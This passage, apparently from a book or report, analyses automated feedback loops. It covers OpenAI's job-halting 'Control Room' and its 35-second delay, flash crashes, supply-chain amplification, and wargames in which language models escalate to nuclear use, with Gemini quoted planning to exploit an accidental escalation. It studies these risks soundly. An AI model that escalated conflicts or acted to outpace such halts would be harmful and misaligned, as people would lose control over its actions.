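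In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before generating anything, the software that runs the model checks the job's identification number with Control Room, and it refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. The shutdown doesn't rely on the job's own code, which researchers change often and which may contain bugs. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

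The 35 seconds covers only the last part of the time budget, from the instruction to the halt. In the September case, it would have been less than half of one per cent of the time from the start of the problem to the end of the run. If the 30-minute rule and Control Room had both worked, the run would have ended about 45 minutes after the problem began. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would hardly change that, but reviewing alerts in ten minutes instead of 30 would save 20 minutes.

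Control Room also can't reverse what a model has already done. If an agent has sent an e-mail or started a program on another computer, blocking its further output doesn't recall the e-mail and may not end the program. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself and applies to its research systems.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the system is doing. It probably is for a model working slowly through websites. At Knight's average rate, a router would build up another $86 million of positions in that time, more than 40 times the account's limit. The car in Tempe went from first detection to impact in less than a sixth of those 35 seconds.

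OpenAI has an advantage over the designers of cars and helicopters, because its models stop producing output if Control Room itself fails, just as they do when somebody presses the switch. This default is sensible for most research, where an unnecessary halt wastes time and money, but it would be dangerous for the Fire Scout, which had to keep flying after it lost contact.

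## How automated loops amplify each other in markets and supply chains

A supervisor who can stop her own system in time may still have no power over the other systems that react to it. Each system can do only what its owner permits while together they do something that none of the owners wanted.

In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist in California, noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for the same book about flies. He followed the prices for several days and worked out that each seller seemed to use a program that based its price on the other's. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other seller's, presumably to undercut it. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the more expensive copy passed $23 million before anyone intervened.

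That multiplier is the loop's feedback gain, the size of each round of a reaction divided by the size of the round before. With a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 100 causes further rounds of 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. When the gain is below 1, the total is the first disturbance divided by (1 − gain), so a gain of 0.9 produces a total ten times the first disturbance. With a gain of 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the reaction continues until something outside the loop stops it.

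### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This is the best-known flash crash, a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses soon afterwards. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

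The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $55,000. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Its selling algorithm was set to target, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. This keeps a sale small compared with the market, which is sensible if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But the company set no minimum price or duration. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier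 sale had taken more than five hours, when the company used human traders and algorithms that took account of price and time.

The first buyers were probably middlemen, including high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any moment. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the fund for the same few buyers. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the market's total. This trading raised the volume that the fund's algorithm was tracking, so the algorithm sold faster.

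From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 the fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators called this "hot-potato" volume. By then the offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell by 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the software does this whenever the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, reports that the next trade in this case would have moved the price by 6.5 points. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the new starting price. After the pause the price steadied, and within seconds it began to climb.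 By 3:06 it was almost back to its 2:32 level.

A separate crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms paused or withdrew at once that few buyers remained for ordinary customers' orders. Some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices, which firms post to satisfy a rule and don't expect anyone to accept. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

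The crash happened without any program exceeding its permission. The fund had authorised the sale of 75,000 contracts, and its algorithm sold that number. The fast traders' programs kept their holdings small, as their owners wanted, and the other firms' systems paused at the thresholds their owners had chosen.

### A toy model of the sale

A simple model shows when an algorithm like the fund's would accelerate its own selling. Suppose each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, including that first sale, because the buyers resell and others react. A minute later the algorithm sells 9% of that volume, so each round of its selling is 0.09 × m times the last. Its selling grows each round if this gain exceeds 1, which happens when m is more than 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11.

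If other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, the algorithm sells 1,800 in its first minute, and then:

| Trading per contract sold (m) | Gain | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 5 | Sales in minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,800 | 3,200 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,800 | 7,400 | 11,700 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 1,800 | 17,900 | None left; all 75,000 sold by minute 7 |

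The real sale was very different from the one in the last row. The fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or roughly 6,700 a minute, when buyers had returned and the price was rising.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, said in its response to the regulators that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, so its algorithm was falling short of its 9% target. At 5%, m, the number of contracts traded because of each one the fund sold, would have to exceed 20 for the selling to feed itself. The market did trade more than 20 contracts for each one the fund sold, but m could be that high only if the fund had caused practically all the trading, and many other people wanted to sell that day.

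If the fund's sales prompted all of the fast traders' activity and nobody else's, m was roughly 8. That gives a gain of about 0.7 at the full 9% and 0.4 at 5%. These rough numbers suggest that the loop amplified the selling but didn't grow without limit. The model also leaves out prices, and a falling price can bring in sellers who don't look at volume.

### Other explanations of the crash

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the regulators finished their report, attributed the crash to the loop between selling and volume. CME objected to blaming the fund at all. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts as the market rallied.

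CME had its exchange's reputation to protect, but its figures agree with the regulators'. The 1.3% is still a poor comparison, because much of the day's volume consisted of traders reselling what they had just bought. It is more informative to count investors who mainly bought or mainly sold that day. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought only about 50,000. If the fund's 35,000 had been missing, the two sides would have been close to balanced. (That is a little too neat, since some of the buyers came only because the price had dropped.)

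The fast traders attracted much of the public blame. Using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2011 that 16 high-frequency accounts had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Together, these accounts rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without trading very differently from usual. The later version of the paper found that the relation between their holdings and the price did not change during the crash, while slower market makers did change their behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that the fast programs traded on 6 May as they did every day, and that their usual trading had a worse effect in a market with few buyers.

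Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, called the fund a red herring. He told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that one trader had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buyers' prices and flooding other firms' systems with data. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex also argued that the fund's algorithm only waited for buyers to come to it. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's trading data and found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. Their finding undercuts Nanex's claim about the algorithm, though a sudden resale of 3,000 contracts could still have done damage.

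In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets contributed to the crash. Arbitrageurs normally buy a contract where it is cheap and sell something equivalent where it is expensive, which connects a seller in one market with buyers in others. If that link breaks, a large seller ["only meets local buyers"], as Menkveld (2017) puts it. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different markets stopped lining up just before the crash, and the shares that lost alignment first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call this evidence suggestive. Their explanation addresses why buyers were missing, so it adds to the regulators' account more than it competes with it.

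In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His program kept four to six very large sell orders several price steps from the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they looked like selling pressure but almost never led to a trade. On 6 May they made up 20 to 29% of sell orders in the E-mini, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao admitted in a settlement that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

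His guilt is clearer than his effect on the market. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed every order in the E-mini to the millisecond and found little or no relation between orders that far from the current price and later price changes. They thought that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the fund's sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. The regulators' original report does not help to clear him, though. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the investigators had all the orders but did not look for spoofing.

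Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders came back because they could now tell which prices were stale. The researchers called this idea tentative, and the regulators did not consider data delays a main cause. With only one crash to study, nobody can separate the effects of the pause and the labelling, which happened seconds apart. Still, the timing of the pause persuaded regulators to introduce similar pauses for individual shares.

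On balance, the evidence supports the regulators' main account. A very large sale entered a thin market, fast traders were willing to hold only a small part of it, and other buyers withdrew as prices fell. The claim that the algorithm's response to volume escalated on its own has the least support.

### Forced selling on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges had a much larger automated cascade in 2025, and one of them published enough data for a researcher to measure the cascade's gain. Many customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency such as bitcoin and never expire. They usually trade with leverage, which means that they control a larger position than they have paid for. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of about 10% wipes out a customer's $1,000. To avoid a loss that the customer can't cover, the exchange's software liquidates her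 position, selling it automatically before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down a little further, which may trigger the next customer's liquidation.

At about 20:50 UTC on 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with 100% tariffs, and bitcoin was soon down about 10% on the day, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. The data firm CoinGecko counts more than $19 billion of forcibly closed positions over two days, including $6.93 billion within 40 minutes and $3.21 billion in a single minute.

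*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) calculated the gain on Hyperliquid, an exchange that makes every trade public. The gain is the amount of new forced selling that each dollar of forced selling triggers. It equals the price fall per dollar sold multiplied by the forced selling that a given price fall triggers. In the first half hour, $100 million of selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, and each 1% fall forced about $59 million of further sales. So $100 million of forced selling led to another $19.5 million, a gain of about 0.2, and the next round would be less than $4 million.

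That is surprisingly low for the largest liquidation event on record. Nearly 88% of the forced selling after the announcement came within 30 minutes, which looks more like a single shock than a long chain reaction. Buyers also withdrew, as they had in 2010. Across six major currencies, a trade on Hyperliquid moved the price between three and nine times as much as usual.

Hyperliquid also had a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions so that they never reach the market. In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million and the backstop absorbed $576 million of it. When losses were too large for the fund, the software closed profitable positions on the other side to cover them. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed at $2.047 billion, concentrated in about five minutes. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), this took $704.6 million from winning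 traders to cover deficits of $304.5 million. The customers had accepted rules that allow this. Still, a trader who had bet on a fall to protect other holdings could lose that protection in the middle of the crash, because the bet had become profitable and the software could close it.

The low gain applies only to Hyperliquid, but the same currencies trade on many exchanges. A forced sale on one lowers the price on the others and can set off liquidations there, which then lower the price on the first. The gain of the whole system may therefore have been higher. Researchers can't measure it the same way because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, as *Where does the criticality live* (2026) notes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) adds that outsiders can't fully audit Binance's decisions.

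Another loop, at Binance, might have worsened the crash. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that Binance valued customers' collateral by the prices on its own exchange instead of an average across several. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65 there, so customers who had pledged it seemed to have too little collateral. Binance acknowledged technical issues, paid about $283 million in compensation and later promised another $300 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). The head of a rival exchange blames Binance's promotion of USDe for turning a shock into a breakdown, but Binance disputes this.

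### How orders grow along a supply chain

Markets like these are tightly coupled, meaning their parts affect each other so quickly that there is little time to correct an error. Supply chains react over days or weeks, which gives people time to think, but the delay also causes amplification.

In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more the further they are from the final customer. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates the minimum size of the effect for a firm that forecasts demand from a moving average. Suppose the paper-buying program has been repaired and now counts the boxes already on their way. Every week it averages the last five weeks of demand and orders enough to cover two weeks at that rate, because deliveries take two weeks.

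The offices normally take 100 boxes a week, but one week they take 110. The five-week average rises by 2, so the program's target of two weeks' stock rises by 4. It orders 114 boxes, 110 to replace those taken and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the program orders only 96. Orders therefore vary by 18 boxes when demand varies by only 10.

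With a lead time of L periods and a forecast from the last p periods, each order is (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variances add up:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For a lead time of two weeks (L = 2) and five weeks of data (p = 5), this gives a minimum ratio of 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. A firm that also adjusts its safety stock to recent swings in demand adds more variation. With 20 weeks of data, the minimum drops to 1.22, because one unusual week has little effect on the average. With a lead time of four weeks and five weeks of data, it rises to 3.88.

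If the paper supplier and the mill that supplies it use the same method, and each sees only the orders it receives, the mill's orders have at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of the offices' demand. Their typical swings are then about three times as large. If all three firms can see what the offices use, the minimum falls to 6.28 times. Sharing the data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because each firm still revises a forecast that covers several weeks.

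Each firm amplifies the variation once, and then the chain ends, so this isn't a runaway loop like the one on Amazon. It could become one if the offices noticed shortages and ordered extra to be safe, since the firms would then be reacting to swings they had caused themselves.

The program's response is also more reasonable than the formula suggests, because the first week's data isn't enough to tell whether the 110 is a blip or the start of a busier year. If demand varies at random around 100, the program should ignore a busy week, and the bullwhip disappears.

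### The beer game

People do considerably worse than the formula's minimum. In the beer game, which *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces to MIT in the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides every week how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar.

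In 1989, John Sterman of MIT analysed 11 of these games, with 44 players. Customers bought four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The factories' orders peaked at 32 cases on average. Teams ran up costs of about $2,000, ten times what a good ordering rule would have cost. Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions and found that players gave beer already on order only about a third of the weight they gave beer in stock. This is a milder form of the original flaw in the paper-buying program. Afterwards, many players wrongly guessed that customer demand had swung wildly.

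Researchers have begun to use language-model agents as players in the game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) recommends the game as a test because each decision is a single number, but its consequences arrive late and depend on what the other players do. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) compares agents that reason at different depths, which an experimenter can't set in human players. Some of these agents try to anticipate how the rest of the chain will respond.

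The setup of such a test affects what a score means. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a language model plays the retailer and fixed equations run the other three firms. The retailer aims to keep 400 units in stock. In week 2, demand jumps from 100 units a week to 400. An order takes one week to reach the wholesaler and the goods take another two to arrive, so for three weeks the retailer receives 100 units a week but needs 400. At the end of those three weeks it owes its customers 500 units, however well the model reasons. It then has to order about 900 units on top of current weekly demand to clear the backlog and restore its stock. Some amplification is therefore correct, and the mistake is to order those 900 units again while they are still on the way.

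The retailer also has the easiest position, because it sees real demand. The test isolates what one agent adds to the swings, but four agents reacting to each other might behave differently. Since the beer game is a famous teaching exercise, a language model may well have read the standard advice to count stock already on order. A good score could reflect that advice more than an ability to manage an unfamiliar supply chain.

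### Markets of simulated traders

Simulations let researchers rerun a market with one rule changed, which is impossible with the real crash of 6 May 2010. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Crashes occurred in its simulated market only when high-frequency traders were present. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated a distressed seller with the same 9% limit as the fund in 2010. Longer gaps between the seller's orders made a crash less likely, which fits the fund's earlier, slower sale. Researchers wrote the traders' rules in both simulations, so the results show that such rules are enough to produce a crash, but real traders may follow different ones.

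Language-model traders are different because the researcher doesn't specify how they will respond to a falling price, though she can still influence their response heavily. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, a simulated stock market whose agents imitate investors who are overconfident and follow the herd. The simulation reproduces booms and crashes, but this is less impressive because the agents were told to act like people who cause them.

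Agents without such a script may be less likely to create price bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a classic experiment in which people trade an asset of known value and usually push its price far above that value. The language models mostly kept the price close to the asset's value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also compares markets in which every trader uses the same model with markets that mix several.

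Traders who behave alike may all want to sell at the same moment, even when each is sensible. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) tested this with false headlines modelled on real hoaxes. The agents reconsidered their positions every four minutes, and those that decided to sell sold everything in one order. The price stayed at $100 until these orders arrived together, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, once slower traders had bought the cheap shares. The market crashed in 30% of runs with 150 agents based on a DeepSeek model, 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

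Agents whose model tended to sell when prices fell could also cause a crash without a hoax, by amplifying a shock that the market would otherwise have absorbed. Hard limits on the agents, combined with a faster way for them to react, prevented both kinds of crash.

The sharp rise between 150 and 200 agents depends on how many bargain hunters the researchers put in the market and how much money they gave them. It also depends on the agents' shared four-minute cycle, since buyers would have had time to respond if the same sales had been spread over an hour. Real agents run on different schedules and instructions, which should soften the rise. How much it softens depends on how many agents rely on the same few models and read the same headline, which can't be learned from a simulation.

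## Whether automated forces could escalate a conflict by accident

In 2010 automated traders helped turn one large sale into a market crash that none of their owners wanted. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, has argued that automated weapons could escalate a military stand-off in a similar way. He calls this a "flash war".

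### The argument for a flash war

Scharre's argument has four premises. Rival automated forces would react to each other at machine speed. Nobody could test their interaction in advance, because each side keeps its software secret. Competition would discourage both sides from building in a delay. Finally, no outside authority could pause the fighting. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

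Suppose two rival navies, Blue and Red, have missile boats that return fire automatically. Blue's software fires 8 missiles for every 10 fired at it, and Red's fires 12 for every 10. Each full round of replies multiplies the number of missiles by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. This is a feedback gain like the ones in markets. Because it is below 1, an exchange set off by an accidental launch slowly dies out. If Blue changes its software to fire 9 missiles for every 10, the gain becomes 1.08 and the exchange grows. Blue's engineers could test the change thoroughly without discovering this, because the gain also depends on Red's response rate.

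Suppose that each side has 200 missiles and that Blue fires ten by mistake. With a gain of 1.08, Red runs out of missiles after about 11 rounds. If the boats respond only to hits, and a missile takes two minutes to arrive, each round takes four minutes and the exchange lasts about 45 minutes. Commanders who stopped it after 12 minutes would prevent most of the firing, although the two sides together would already have launched about 70 missiles. But if the boats respond as soon as they detect a launch, the exchange might be over in a minute or two.

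### How well the comparison with markets holds

Armed forces move much more slowly than trading orders. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, whereas one of the sudden share-price crashes lasted 25 milliseconds. Machine speed therefore matters mainly for the decision to fire and for actions such as jamming and cyber attacks, whose effects can be almost immediate. Boats also run out of missiles, and reloading them or sending more to widen the fight takes hours and normally requires orders from people.

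Testing how rival automated systems interact is harder in war than in finance. Neither militaries nor trading firms can see their rivals' software, but trading programs interact every day, and a cautious firm can start with small trades. Opposing weapons may not interact until a crisis.

Competition pushes militaries to act quickly, since a ship that waits for approval to fire may be sunk. But commanders sometimes accept the delay, as the US Air Force did in 2003 when it required approval for each Patriot shot. It could do so because few Iraqi missiles were coming. Commanders facing hundreds of missiles would find it much harder to wait.

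Scharre is right that war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt everyone at once. Exchanges could also cancel trades after the 2010 crash, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed. Each government can order its own forces to stop, but the order may not get through, and stopping first is dangerous when the other side may continue. Rivals could agree on rules beforehand. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre leaves open whether the United States, Russia and China have any room for such an agreement.

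The step from a skirmish to a war is the weakest in the argument, because governments usually have to decide to keep fighting. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. The drone carried no crew, which made the strike easier to call off. A machine that sank a crewed ship by mistake would put the victims' government under far more pressure to retaliate. Even so, the argument better supports an unplanned exchange of fire than an unplanned war.

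### No recorded case so far

No publicly documented conflict has yet escalated because autonomous systems on opposing sides reacted to each other. In the known accidents, the Patriot batteries fired on their own side's aircraft, and the drones that reportedly chose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia were carrying out an attack that people had planned. When Scharre discussed such a "flash war" in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still raised it as a question and took his example from the stock market.

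The lack of known cases of automated forces escalating a conflict by accident is only mildly reassuring. Few opponents have faced each other with weapons that fire without human approval, so there have been few chances for it to happen. An accidental exchange of fire could also be mistaken for an ordinary skirmish, because an investigator would need both sides' logs to work out what started it.

### The nuclear false alarms

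The closest historical evidence comes from computers that wrongly reported a nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer. According to a memorandum to President Carter published by the National Security Archive, the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

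Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

A faulty computer chip caused three more false warnings in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The most serious was on 3 June. The system's routine messages gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the numbers on the screens kept changing. When officers checked with NORAD, its sensors showed no attack.

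One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980.

On 6 June the computers produced almost the same data again. This time staff handled it without calling the formal threat conference they had held three days earlier, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), but some bomber crews still started their engines.

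In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when the warning system reported five American missiles, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in introducing the interview with Scharre. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and ground radar could not yet have seen real missiles, so he had no second source that could settle the matter. He reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

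### Judgement or luck

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that AI decision aids would be destabilising because they would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Petrov's case supports this view best, since he relied on his idea of what an American attack would look like. The American cases support it less well, because staff compared the warning with data from other sensors, which a computer could also do. They mainly needed a second source and time to consult it. An automatic system set to retaliate after five minutes would have fired in 1979, one minute before people ruled out an attack.

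After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memo quoted by Time that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. The record of five alarms without a launch is too short to support that claim. Even if each alarm had had a 45% chance of leading to a launch, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all five without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true chance of a launch was probably far lower because staff had procedures for checking alarms, but the lack of a launch in five cases does not prove it.

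Luck helped too, because in each American case the fault left some other sensor unaffected, and none of those alarms came during a direct confrontation between the superpowers. In a confrontation, officers expecting an attack might have believed their screens more readily, as the crew of the Vincennes did with their mistaken reports.

The 1979 alarm could also have started a flash war, because a computer error led American forces to take steps that the Soviet Union might have been able to see. If Soviet commanders had responded by raising their own alert, American officers would have had real activity to worry about as well as a false warning. This didn't happen because people reacted slowly enough for satellite data to show first that the warning was false.

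### The RAND wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tested the interaction more directly with a wargame, in which people play the two sides of an imagined conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game's scenario, a future confrontation in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

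The players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because a government that takes people out of the loop to look determined does so at the height of a crisis, when a mistaken shot is most likely to draw a response. The other side might not notice the change, or might take it for preparation to attack.

The forces in this game were hypothetical, so someone had to decide how the machines would behave. The game shows how unintended escalation could happen, but a single game can't establish how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios.

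### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run far more games when language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model lead eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyber attack, and others with no conflict.

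The researchers scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. They then averaged each nation's daily total. These are the results for the simulations that began peacefully, with ten runs per model:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear attacks per simulation | Average escalation score |
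|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The eight nations controlled by GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear attack every two simulated weeks. Only 0.21% of their actions were nuclear attacks, but they took hundreds of actions in that time. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, was far worse. It once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

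The escalation score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4 never used violence, yet it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes launched nuclear weapons. Fifteen acts of posturing add as much to the score as one nuclear attack, and GPT-4 took about three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat. The violent and nuclear actions themselves are therefore a more useful measure. Rivera and colleagues also found that every model built up its military and that none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days.

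Those models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 later models.

Instructions and settings can change the behaviour considerably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks in ten simulations. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost zero cut the score by 48%. Escalation still grew over the 14 days in both cases.

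Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That is a lot to infer from one small model in one scenario. Their remedy also depends on the user wanting restraint. A commander who fears losing could just as easily tell the model to be bolder.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crisis games as leaders of two nuclear powers, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

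The rules favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A player trying to win had little reason to make a concession. The models' input described the actions in words and left out their numerical ranks, but it showed how the territory changed after each turn.

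Payne also included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe and never made one milder. Only the player who had chosen the action learned that the escalation was unintended. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen, and in the third Gemini chose all-out war.

Those accidents are the part of the experiment closest to a flash war, and the models did not always take steps to repair them. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". A human leader might do the same, but might also call the other side to explain.

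In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each question five times. The models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but the share of answers that threatened or used them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

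The 2% and 95% figures differ partly because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one nuclear attack. A low rate per decision can therefore still be dangerous in a system that makes many decisions. The rest of the difference is probably due to Payne's rules and to each side escalating in response to the other, though the two studies also used different models and scenarios.

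### From games to fielded systems

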